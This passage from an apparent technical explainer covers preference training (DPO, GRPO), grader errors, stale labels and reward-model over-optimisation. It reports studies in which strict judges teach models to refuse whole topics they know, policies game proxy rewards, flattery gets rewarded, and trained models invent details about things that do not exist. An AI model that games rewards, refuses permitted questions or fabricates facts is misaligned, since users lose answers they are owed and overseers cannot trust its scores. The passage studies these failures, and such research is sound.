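| Rating instead of true/false | lower in 4 of 4 settings with the larger judge, higher in 3 of 4 with the smaller | lower in 8 of 8 | higher in 10 of 16 comparisons |
| Verdict before critique | best of the three formats in 5 of 8 | no consistent change | best or joint best in 12 of 16 |
| All criteria in one call | lower in 7 of 8 | higher in 7 of 8 | higher in 6 of 16 |

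The more accurate format didn't always produce the better policy. With the larger judge, ratings were less accurate than true/false verdicts in every setting, yet they produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. With the smaller judge, ratings were usually more accurate but produced the better policy in only three of eight.

One possible explanation is that GRPO compares each answer's score with the mean for its group. If a judge scores every answer to a prompt one point too high, its accuracy falls, but the group mean also rises by one point, so the advantages don't change. Training depends on distinguishing between answers to the same prompt, and a rating from 0 to 10 can do this more finely than a true-or-false label.

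Fewer ties don't guarantee a better policy. When GPT-OSS-20B judged the 1.7-billion-parameter policy's medical answers without writing critiques, the uniformity rate rose from 6.2% to 38.8%, so more than a third of the groups provided no training signal. The policy still scored 0.262 and 0.323 on the two medical tests, compared with 0.261 and 0.321 in the reference setting.

Most differences between policies are small, and ten wins out of 16 could easily be luck. The accuracy figures for ratings and true/false verdicts are also calculated differently, since a rating one point off still earns 90% credit. Three larger models supplied the reference labels in place of people, and one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the final policies. The study gives good reason to run a small training test before choosing a judging format, but it is weak evidence for preferring any one format in general.

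### Weighting labels and choosing a batch size

Human and machine labels can enter the same loss with different weights:

total loss = sum of (weight × loss for the pair) / sum of the weights

With equal weights, the 131 human labels carry 41% of the total weight in the hypothetical team's training. If each human label counts four times, as in the RLTHF experiments, that share rises to 73%.

Giving human labels four times the weight would make the model learn mostly from pairs whose answers were nearly equal, because most of the human labels are on pairs with narrow score margins. These make up 34% of the data, but the weighting gives them 62% of the influence. One remedy is to give the extra weight only to pairs on which the human reviewers agreed.

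The team could instead soften the machine labels. It estimates that about 5% of them are wrong, so it could train on each one as 95% for the chosen answer and 5% for the rejected one. The loss for such a pair is lowest at a reward gap of 2.9, and widening the gap further raises the loss.

There is less evidence on how labels change a model's weights than on the labels themselves. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports three DPO runs on the same 80,000 prompts, each using preference labels from a different model. The trained model's score on a test of difficult instructions rose from 18.3 to 51.9, 53.8 or 55.4, depending on the labeller, with overlapping error ranges. The choice of machine labeller made little difference there, though no run used human labels.

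Nie and colleagues compared reward models trained on different versions of the same human labels. One was trained only on pairs where three annotators agreed, and another on one randomly chosen vote per pair. Both reached about 71% accuracy on pairs with unanimous labels, up from 67% without training. On a test set with single votes, neither improved by much more than a percentage point. Single votes may therefore be good enough for training when the task is a matter of taste, but a team should test on pairs that several people labelled. The researchers expect factual tasks to need stricter agreement.

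The batch size is the number of pairs that the model processes before each change to its weights. Published DPO runs use batches as small as 2 (*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*) and 8 (*TPMM-DPO*, 2026). One pass through 320 pairs takes 40 updates with batches of 8 and five with batches of 64. A single wrong label supplies roughly an eighth of the update in a batch of 8, and much less in a batch of 64. In GRPO, uniform groups reduce the useful batch size. If a third of the groups in a batch of 64 prompts are uniform, only about 43 prompts contribute to the update.

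### Stale answers

By the time a pair of answers leaves the queue, the model that wrote them may be several versions old. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the main limitation of standard DPO. The DPO loss doesn't correct for it. When the reference is a copy of the current model, every pair starts with a loss of 0.69, however often the model would write the rejected answer. If the March version invented citations in 20% of its answers and the June version does so in 1%, pairs from March would still push the June model away from invented citations as hard as if its rate were 20%. Part of the update would then go toward correcting a fault that the model has nearly lost.

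The system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's question, is part of x in both losses, and it can also go out of date. Suppose the laptop shop's system prompt gave a 30-day return period until spring and now gives 14 days. A pair stored with the old prompt trains the model for instructions it will never receive again. If a script swaps in the new prompt, the 30-day answer that a reviewer correctly chose becomes wrong.

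Training on fresh answers worked better in most experiments. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), a summarisation model trained on five rounds of new pairs improved much more than one trained five times on the first round's pairs. The second model stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass, although repetition may explain part of this. In *CroCo* (2026), a model trained on pairs that another model had written gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing, whereas training it on its own answers helped in 10 of 14 settings.

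However, fresh answers aren't always better. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) reports cases where a model's own answers didn't help, and argues that answer quality and diversity also matter. This fits the earlier finding by Tsai and colleagues that reference answers from GPT-4o improved training.

Reward models also become less accurate as their training labels age. Nie and colleagues trained one on labels up to September 2024. It chose the preferred answer in 72.5% of that month's pairs from stored conversations, but in only 56% to 58% of pairs from the next three batches. For pairs from live chats with annotators, its accuracy fell from 61% to about 50%, no better than guessing. Retraining with each new batch restored most of the lost accuracy.

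Old prompts can make training less effective even when the answers are new. Nie and colleagues compared two training runs that differed only in whether the prompts came from conversations with the latest model or with earlier versions. Among users who chatted at all, the model trained on recent prompts produced 10.6% more engagement. Old conversations also contain the old model's habits. When the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, the policy's average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, which they attribute to emojis in the earlier turns.

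The easiest precaution is to run the queued prompts on the current model before training. If the fault has gone, the team drops the pair. If it persists, the new faulty answer replaces the old rejected one, and a correction written by a person can usually stay as the chosen answer. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes a compromise for teams that can't label continuously. They generate a batch of answers from the current model in advance and mix it with older data.

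### Feedback in rounds

Developers have long dealt with stale labels by working in rounds. They collect answers from the current model, have them labelled, train, and start again with the new model. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their models with fresh human feedback about once a week in 2022, and Meta collected human preferences for Llama 2 in weekly batches in 2023.

CharacterFlywheel documents a slower and much larger version of the same cycle, which produced 15 model versions in about 15 months. In each round, Meta gathered conversations from users and internal testers and removed unsafe and private material. Annotators then compared answers, flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies. The researchers retrained the reward models on all the labels so far and trained the chat model with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. They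 reserved DPO for urgent fixes to safety and style. They eventually chose GRPO for the reinforcement learning stage, after it did slightly better in a live test than a version of DPO that used freshly generated pairs.

The rewards came mainly from the annotators' preferences. Thumbs-up ratings were far more common, but users tended to give them at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or saying goodnight. A policy trained directly on those ratings could learn to flatter users, so the researchers used them only to help select examples for supervised fine-tuning.

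Each round can continue from the previous round's model or start from the original one. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, some experiments with a small model began with examples of a personality trait. The trait grew stronger over successive rounds of DPO when each round continued from the previous round's model, but not when each started from the original. Starting from the original takes more computing time, but it prevents one round's mistakes from becoming the next round's starting point.

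### The check before release

A new model should replace the old one only after a comparison on prompts not used in training or reward modelling. Meta's checks included public benchmarks, safety tests, reward-model scores and conversations in which annotators saw a reply from each model at every turn. The software picked one reply at random to continue the conversation, so that neither model's replies would dominate it. The final check was a live A/B test that sent about 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the old one for a week.

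Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. Version 12 had an unusually high win rate of 70.7% according to one reward model, yet engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Reward models are therefore a poor final check on a policy trained against them. Engagement is also an imperfect measure, since people may chat for longer without being better off.

A release check also needs limits on what may get worse. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, down from 68.0% for the general-purpose model it came from, and 66.6% on a programming test, down from 86.0%. Meta could accept these drops in a model for social chat, but they would be unacceptable in a coding assistant.

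The invented team can test the new model on its 80 reserved prompts instead of on millions of users. Reviewers could compare the old and new models' answers to each prompt without knowing which is which. The new model would have to win about 50 of the 80 comparisons for the team to rule out luck at the usual 95% level. A smaller improvement might be real, but showing that would take more prompts.

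### Teachers in the loop

*Improving Generative AI Student Feedback* (2025) shows how the whole process can work on a small scale. Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech built a system that suggests written comments on students' probability homework in a Stanford University course. The system was not used for grading. Teaching assistants used it in two runs of the course, with 330 students and 15 assistants in the first and 289 students and 13 assistants in the second.

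The first model was Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on comments from earlier years. The labels came from feedback that the assistants had to write anyway. For each piece of work, the assistant saw one suggestion from this model and one from GPT-4o, and could pick one, edit one or write a new comment. A pick produced one preference pair, while an edited or new comment produced two, with the assistant's text as the chosen answer and each suggestion as a rejected one.

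After each assignment, the researchers trained the model with DPO on an average of 1,408 pairs, which took about seven hours on three graphics cards. The new version then wrote suggestions for the next assignment, so the data was never more than one assignment old. (The paper prints the DPO loss without its minus sign. Anyone who minimised the printed formula would train the model to prefer the rejected comments, but the researchers used a standard software library.)

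Most of the pairs trained the model to write like the assistants, since few pairs compared two machine suggestions. On the first assignment, assistants wrote 71.2% of the comments themselves. Each of those comments produced two pairs, so at least 83% of the resulting pairs had an assistant's text as the chosen answer.

In the blind comparison, ten current or former members of the course staff read pairs of comments on student work that the model hadn't seen. They preferred the DPO model's comment in 56.8% of cases and GPT-4o's in 40.2% (p = 0.007), and rejected both in the remaining 3%. They also rated the DPO model's comments as more insightful, at 3.13 out of 5 against 2.79 for GPT-4o and 2.82 for the model before DPO. Those who preferred GPT-4o's comments often found the DPO model's wordy or awkward.

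Results from the course itself were more mixed:

| Assignment | Own model's suggestion | GPT-4o's suggestion | Assistant's own comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before DPO) | 12.5% | 16.3% | 71.2% |
| 2 | 29.7% | 21.1% | 49.2% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 14.8% | 68.9% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 13.8% | 58.7% |

The DPO model beat GPT-4o on all three of these later assignments, but its results did not improve steadily from round to round. The assignments differed, and a single assistant marked each problem, so one person's preferences could change the results considerably. On the fourth assignment, a formatting bug hid the equations in students' work from both models, so the results aren't comparable. A trial on a few real submissions before release might have caught the bug.

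Even on the best assignment, assistants wrote nearly half of the comments themselves. The blind study shows that about 1,400 pairs per round can make a small model's comments more appealing to the people who teach the course. Woodrow and colleagues didn't test whether students learned more from those comments.

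## How errors in automated verdicts pass into the trained model

The hypothetical team expects about nine wrong labels among the 189 that nobody checked. Correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh nine unrelated mistakes, but perhaps not nine mistakes about the same topic. The damage therefore depends on whether the errors share a topic as well as on how many there are.

### Random error shrinks the signal

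An error is random if every verdict has the same chance of being wrong, whatever the question or answer. Suppose a right answer should earn 1 and a wrong one 0, but the grader flips each verdict with probability e. A right answer then earns 1 − e on average and a wrong one earns e:

gap = (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

With an error rate of e = 0.2, right answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong answers 0.2, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6. As long as e is below one half, right answers still receive more reward on average, so training pushes the model in the right direction with a weaker signal. At one half the signal disappears, and above it wrong answers receive more reward on average.

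GRPO slightly complicates the effect of errors because it divides by the spread of the scores in each group. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) analyzed the case where an error flips every score in a group at once, which reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability e, an answer whose advantage would be A without errors has an expected advantage of (1 − e)A − eA, or (1 − 2e)A. If errors affect answers individually, the average gap between right and wrong answers is the same, but a single flip can put a wrong answer above a right one in the same group.

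In one experiment, Qwen3 8B was trained on 374 short Python problems with deliberately corrupted test results. With correct rewards, the model scored 0.890 on new problems. Flipping the results for up to 20% of the groups of answers lowered the score by less than 0.01, and flipping 30% lowered it by about 0.02, but at 40% performance dropped substantially. These estimates are imprecise, and the true loss at 20% could be as large as 0.029. Flipping the results for individual answers seemed to do more harm. At a 10% rate, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without errors, though the figure for individual answers comes from only two runs.

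The experiment generated new random errors each time a problem came up, so a problem scored wrongly on one pass was usually scored correctly on the next. Real graders rarely work this way; an outdated answer key, for example, produces the same wrong verdict every time.

### When refusing pays better than answering

Now suppose that the model may say "I don't know" and earn 0.5, while an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. If the model is right with probability q on some kind of question and the grader flips verdicts at random, answering earns

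q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = e + (1 − 2e)q

For any e below 0.5, this is above 0.5 exactly when q is above 0.5. Random flips therefore don't change which questions are worth answering.

A systematic error, which recurs across one kind of question or answer, can change which response earns the most reward. Suppose abstaining earns 0.5 and a judge accepts only 40% of right answers about one topic. A model that is always right on that topic earns an average of 0.4 by answering, so it learns to abstain on questions it can answer perfectly. If the topic makes up 2% of the prompts and the judge is right about everything else, its overall error rate is only 1.2% (0.6 × 2%). A judge that is 98.8% accurate could therefore teach the model to refuse a whole topic, while a grader that flips 30% of its verdicts at random would not, because right answers would still earn an average of 0.7.

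Grading errors that all go in one direction can do harm even when they are spread evenly across answers. If a grader rejects 38% of right answers and never accepts a wrong one, an answer with probability q of being right earns 0.62q on average. If abstaining earns 0.5, answering is better only when q is above 0.81, so the model learns to abstain whenever it is moderately unsure.

### Twelve verdicts and a lost category

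In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested what a model learns from a grader under this reward scheme. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in 814 GRPO runs to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". In each run, they trained the model on 750 questions from one of three public datasets and tested it on about 750 others.

The graders included an answer key and five open judges that were about the same size as the models and were given only the question and the answer. Two better-informed graders were Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a small judge that had access to the reference answer. Yue and Vance also built graders with errors they inserted by hand.

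A small judge returns a probability that the answer is correct, and the researchers choose the threshold for accepting it. At the default of 0.5, the judge built on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70% to 80% of all answers, including many wrong ones, and the models trained on its verdicts learned to answer nearly everything. The researchers therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained model's answers. At the strictest setting for Llama, an answer needed a probability above 0.98, so the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, a correct answer to which it had given a probability of 0.96.

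Of the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the strict judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. The researchers then tested the trained model on other former states, such as the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. Before training, it gave 187 of these capitals correctly, and afterwards it refused to give 98% of them. It still answered almost all the questions about present-day countries.

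| Grader during training | Known former-state capitals refused, Qwen | Known former-state capitals refused, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Small judge shown the reference answer | 0% | 0% |
| Small judge, default threshold | 0% | 0% |
| Small judge, accepting 50% of answers | 15% | 88% |
| Small judge, accepting 35% of answers | 82% | 98% |
| Answer key with random rejections, equally frequent abstention | 19% | 50% |

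The last row shows that strictness accounts for part of the loss, especially for Llama. To isolate the effect of the 12 verdicts, Yue and Vance copied another strict judge's rejections into a fixed list and edited only those 12 entries. When the list rejected none, four, eight and all 12 of the answers, Llama refused to name 31%, 85%, 91% and 97% of the capitals it knew, respectively. Qwen refused to name 15%, 41%, 81% and 76%.

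They repeated the test for Llama with a more lenient list that accepted about as many answers as the answer key. Llama refused 5% of the questions about capitals when the list accepted all 12 training answers and 90% when it rejected them. Its abstention rate across all test questions was slightly lower in the runs where it refused most of the capitals (6%, compared with 8%).

Training can amplify a judge's uneven treatment of different topics. A strict judge built on OLMo-2 accepted 16% of Llama's right answers about former states and 54% of those about present-day states. Abstaining earned a reward of 0.5, which lies between those rates, and the trained model refused 89% of the questions in the first group and 5% in the second. But expected reward doesn't fully explain the refusals. With four of the 12 training answers rejected, answering still earned an average of 0.67 on the questions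 Llama knew, yet the trained model refused most of the category. Expected reward alone also failed to explain the differences between judges.

Training had changed how often the model tried to answer much more than which facts it could recall. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused. The loss was similar for questions asking which country a place is in. Of the new questions that Llama had been able to answer correctly, models trained with strict judges refused 83%, those trained with random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

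### Which errors carry over to new questions

Errors on individual answers had little effect outside the training set. Yue and Vance built one grader that accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a rule with no pattern a model could learn. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to training questions, because the model had memorised which wrong answers the grader would accept. On new questions, it accepted 35% to 36%, about the rate expected by chance.

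Correct verdicts had little effect on new questions either. Training with the answer key or one of the two better-informed judges corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions than training with a grader that had no access to the truth. The model has no verdict for a new question, so its answer depends on its own confidence and on what it has learned about that kind of question.

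When wrong rejections were spread over all kinds of questions, the models refused more broadly. On the dataset NQ-open, the answer key listed too few acceptable wordings and rejected 37% to 39% of right answers, close to the 38% in the calculation above. Llama then abstained on 70% of new questions, and four of the six Qwen runs said "I don't know" to everything. An answer key that rejects correct paraphrases can therefore do as much damage as a poor judge.

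### Why a jury of judges didn't help

A common remedy for unreliable judges is to use several and take a majority vote. If their errors are independent, five judges that are each wrong 20% of the time produce a wrong majority only about 6% of the time. But if all five reject the same right answers, the majority vote rejects them too.

Yue and Vance trained models with a majority vote of their five small judges, set to accept 35% of answers. The vote separated right answers from wrong ones better than the individual judges did, but it still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 former-state answers. The models trained with it refused to answer questions about 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the capitals they had known. Four of the judges came from different developers, but when one of them rejected a right answer on PopQA, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

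A more lenient jury might have done better. It would have rejected only two or four of the 12 answers, but the researchers didn't train a model with it. Before paying for five judges, a team should check whether the judges make different mistakes on the same answers.

### Letting the model vote on its own answers

The best label-free alternative used no judge. Before training, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know".

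Averaged over both models and all three datasets, this method scored 0.2 points below the answer key on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. Its models refused only 9% and 11% of the questions about capitals of former states whose answers they had known. The vote doesn't use an outside judge, so it can't pass on a judge's errors about a particular kind of question.

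However, the vote can pass on the model's own overconfidence. On the TriviaQA dataset, Qwen's answers were right only 47% of the time when 20 to 25 samples agreed, and the vote scored 3.4 points below the answer key. Requiring 27 matching answers fixed this, but finding the right cutoff takes a sample with human labels or reference answers. Sonnet and the judge with the reference answers scored 2.0 and 3.1 points higher than the vote on average and kept the capitals, so a well-informed grader is still worth having if a team can afford one.

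This evidence comes from one preprint on small models and short factual questions, with two to six runs for most settings. The models were also rewarded for abstaining, which made it easy for them to stop answering a category of questions. In preference training, they could learn to do this only if refusals appeared among the answers being compared. The researchers tried to extend the work to open-ended requests, but trained no model because the judges' rejections weren't concentrated in particular categories. The experiments with hand-edited verdicts are good evidence that a few consistent errors can make a model stop answering a category in this setting, but it isn't known how often this happens in ordinary RLHF.

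### What an audit would catch

Suppose a team had audited the 750 verdicts before training by having people check a random 10%. The chance that the sample misses all 11 wrong rejections is

0.9^11 ≈ 0.31

On average, a sample of 75 audited verdicts contains 1.1 on capitals of former states. The chance of finding none or exactly one is about 70%, and one wrongly rejected capital looks like an isolated mistake. The pattern would be even harder to notice with this judge because, at the strict setting, it rejected 56% of all of Llama's right answers. The sample would therefore include about 35 wrong rejections, of which perhaps one would concern a former state. The random audit would show that the judge was too strict, but not that it was about to remove a category from the training data.

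A stratified audit takes a fixed number of verdicts from each kind of question. With 15 kinds and five verdicts from each, it needs the same 75 human labels. If former-state capitals are one of the kinds, the five verdicts come from 17 questions, and the judge wrongly rejected 11 of those. The sample would miss all 11 about once in a thousand audits and include at least two of them 97% of the time. Two or more wrong rejections out of five would give the team good reason to check the other 12 verdicts.

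However, this works only if the questions are sorted into the right kinds. PopQA groups all 142 of its capital questions in the training set under "capital", and most are about familiar countries. Five verdicts drawn from that group would miss every wrong rejection of a former-state capital about 66% of the time, which is worse than the random audit. Of the ten kinds of question Yue and Vance compared, "capital" had the lowest rejection rate for Llama, at 18%, because the accepted answers about present-day countries hid the wrong rejections.

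A team can start checking the judge without human labels. It finds the answers that the untrained model gives almost every time, then counts how many the judge rejects for each kind of question. In the experiments, about 90% of answers that appeared in at least 31 of 32 samples were right. The strict judges rejected 75% of such answers about former states, compared with 39% to 46% of such answers overall. Someone should also read the rejected answers, because a person who sees Rome, Constantinople and Vienna listed together may notice a kind of question that the dataset's categories don't include.

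After training, the team can compare the old and new models on questions the old one answered reliably, and sort the new refusals by topic. The overall numbers won't show whether the new model has stopped answering a particular category of question. Models trained with strict judges refused 25.5 of every 100 new questions despite knowing the answer, compared with 26.6 for models that were trained with random rejections and abstained equally often.

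For its own labels, the invented team could add a few checks per topic to its random audit, to look for clusters of errors.

### The dispute over noisy rewards

Two studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about how much reward errors matter. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues argue in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) that inexpensive judges can train nearly as good a model as expensive ones. Zhu and Kang argue in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) that current methods can't make up for wrong labels.

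The first study trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, using judges that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Three expensive models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) provided the reference verdicts and scored the trained models. Models trained with a cheap judge, Gemma 4 26B, scored on average only one point below those trained with the best judge tested. Grading with Gemma cost about $0.45 per 1,000 medical tasks, compared with $133 for Opus. An even cheaper option fell 2.7 points short on average and 6.2 points short on the full set of medical questions.

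A judge's agreement with the reference judges only loosely predicted these results. On the difficult medical questions, Gemma 4 26B had an F1 score of 0.76 as a judge, and training with it produced one of the best models. Qwen3 8B had about the same F1 score, but the model trained with it did worse than one with no training. The cause is unclear because the study didn't examine which errors mattered.

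Zhu and Kang trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using the model's own wrong answers as the answer keys. They first had to clean the "100% wrong" dataset from an earlier study, because at least 16% of its supposedly wrong answers were right. This casts doubt on the earlier finding that models learn almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. They also found errors in 372 of 600 real examples of questions turned into database queries, and compared training on the original and corrected versions.

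| Study | Source of error | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, coding | random flips, redrawn on each pass | under 1 point lower at rates up to 20%, about 2 points lower at 30% |
| Plesner and colleagues, professional questions | cheap judges | 1 to 3 points below the best judge tested, on average |
| Zhu and Kang, mathematics | the model's own wrong answers used as keys | accuracy 1.5% lower with 10% wrong keys, 9.8% lower with 100% |
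| Zhu and Kang, database queries | people's annotation errors in 62% of examples | accuracy 5.7% to 12.1% lower |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in how many labels were wrong. When 10% of the answer keys were wrong, performance in mathematics fell only slightly. The largest drops came from data in which most or all of the labels were wrong.

A wrong answer key does the most damage when it matches a mistake the model already tends to make. Any answer that doesn't match the key earns 0, including the right one. When no answer in a group matches, the rewards tie and the model learns nothing from the group. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys did match the model's existing mistakes, so training reinforced them, and the model earned 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on the right ones.

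The difference between random and systematic error explains much of the dispute. The errors in the coding experiment had no fixed pattern, while the errors Zhu and Kang studied were tied to particular questions and stayed the same throughout training. Zhu and Kang make a similar argument. They found that a method designed to correct for random reward errors didn't reliably help.

Whether errors follow a pattern doesn't fully explain the harm they do. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as answer keys, the trained model did worse than the untrained one, by 6.7% to 27.8%. Those keys had no pattern, but each stayed fixed and almost none could reward a right answer. The cheap judges probably made systematic errors and still trained good models. This may be because the study measured average scores, which can hide a loss on one kind of question, and the reference judges may share some of the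 cheap judges' biases. Yue and Vance ran a more direct test, keeping the number of wrongly rejected answers about the same and changing which questions the rejections fell on. When the rejections followed one strict judge's own pattern, Llama refused questions about 96% of the former-state capitals it had known and 5% of the present-day ones. When a rule with no pattern scattered the rejections, it refused 95% and 60%. When the rejections covered whole kinds of question but no capitals, it refused none of either. Under the same three conditions, Qwen refused 77%, 32% and 1% of the former-state capitals. With a similar number of errors, which questions they fell on therefore made a large difference to what the model lost, at least on short factual questions and for models that could abstain.

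### Position, length and related models

Judges also have biases that have little to do with quality. Some favour whichever answer comes first. Suppose a judge picks the first answer in 20% of pairs without regard to content and is right in the rest. If the pipeline always puts the old model's answer first, all the errors favour the old model. If it randomises the order, the judge is wrong in about 10% of pairs, but the errors are random and favour neither model. Judging each pair in both orders and keeping only consistent verdicts removes more of these errors, but doubles the number of judgements.

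A preference for long answers is harder to remove because length is a property of the answer itself. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted wrong answers of at least five words 80% of the time. About two-thirds of the effect on training questions carried over to new ones, compared with 1% when the grader accepted wrong answers without a pattern. A model can make any answer longer, so it can apply what it learned from these errors to any question.

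Answers sometimes improved as they got longer. With one judge, Llama's answers on NQ-open grew from 15 to 29 characters on average, and about a third of the wrong answers became right. The audit behind that figure was lenient on a few of the longer answers, but most of those the researchers read were real corrections.

Judges may also favour their own answers and those of related models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when one model writes the training data and then judges the model trained on it. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the trained models in pairs.

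The study's "preference leakage score" measures how far a judge's win rate for its own trained model exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that model. If the related judge gives a model 60% and the other judge gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 10 points, for a score of 20%. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the score depended strongly on how closely the judge and the data writer were related:

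| Relationship between judge and data writer | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

The size of the effect also depended on which judges the researchers compared. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the effect was close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7% for the two smaller models), even though each judged a model trained on its own answers. The main experiment had no human verdicts, so it shows that the judges' disagreements favored models trained on their own answers, but not which judge was closer to people's preferences.

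The score fell to 5.2% when the judges only chose between existing answers for DPO, which is the most relevant result for a feedback queue. A model seems to pick up much more of a judge's style by copying its text than by learning from its choices. The invented team's machine labels therefore carry less of this risk than machine-written corrections would.

A judge's preference for its own answers had a smaller measured effect on public rankings. GPT-4 Preview ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where it was the judge, than on LMArena, which uses people's votes. Three Vicuna models related to GPT-4 ranked 1.33 places higher on average. With so few models, these differences could have other causes.

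A prompt meant to reduce GPT-4's bias toward related models didn't help. Li and colleagues collected human-labeled pairs in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4, and measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose the related answer than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points without the prompt and 18.3 with it. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate calibration set lowered the difference to 7.3. A simpler option is to use judges from different model families for the training labels and the release check, although the shared rejections among Yue and Vance's judges show that judges from different developers can make the same mistakes.

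## Training that raises the score but not the quality

The judges in the previous section were wrong about former capitals before training began, and the models did nothing to find that mistake. Training can also lead a policy to answers that score well because of judging mistakes nobody knew about. The policy writes many thousands of answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more common, whatever the reason for the high score. Reward hacking means raising the score in ways that don't serve the score's purpose. Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy score (from the reward model or judge) keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls.

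Training can raise the reward model's score without improving the answers, even if every preference label is right. Suppose all the answers in a team's preference pairs are between 50 and 300 words long, and the longer answer in a pair is usually better. The reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. If a policy's answers start at 150 words, training improves both their score and their quality until they reach about 300 words. At 900 words the score is still rising, but most readers stop before the end.

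### Where the two curves part

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Having people judge answers throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

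They measured how far a policy had moved as d, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score, one for best-of-n sampling (drawing n answers and keeping the one the proxy likes best) and one for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves early on, and β sets how fast the improvement wears away. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n would go like this:

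| Distance d | KL divergence | Answers drawn per prompt | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

In this example, choosing the best of 22,000 answers gives no better result than choosing the best of six. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it still fitted when they tested it on samples of up to 60,000.

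Larger proxy models and more labels both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance, which is another reason for the hypothetical team with 320 pairs not to train one. Quadrupling the number of labels helped a lot, but training on the same labels four times didn't.

Gao and colleagues describe two separate causes. One is noise. If the proxy score is true quality plus unrelated noise, part of any gain in the score is only luck, and when both are normally distributed the real part is

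share of the gain that is real = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the noise has a third of the variance of quality, 75% of the gain in score is real. Noise of this kind inflates the score but can't lower quality. The drop in quality comes mainly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, such as the 900-word ones.

Training against a flawed proxy can make quality peak and then fall when the proxy's errors favour something the policy can produce more of. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes, an error that raises every score equally does no harm.

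### A flat average that hid two bad habits

The 2022 curves come from GPT-3 models trained mostly without a KL penalty. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, repeated the exercise with newer open models and a penalty in place. They trained small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 policies against small reward models from the same two families, and the average of two larger reward models served as the gold score. To measure the damage they calculated

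share of the gain that isn't real = 1 − (gain in gold score / gain in proxy score)

If the proxy score rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold score by 1.2, then 40% of the proxy gain is not matched by the gold score. At the end of training, this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the combination of policy and reward model. The gold score mostly flattened instead of falling. In one run, it peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed level while the proxy score kept rising.

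A flat average sounds harmless, but the researchers also asked the models ordinary factual questions, and questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist:

| Model | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
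| Qwen, with Qwen reward model | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama, with Qwen reward model | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen, with Llama reward model | 21% | 67% | 17% |
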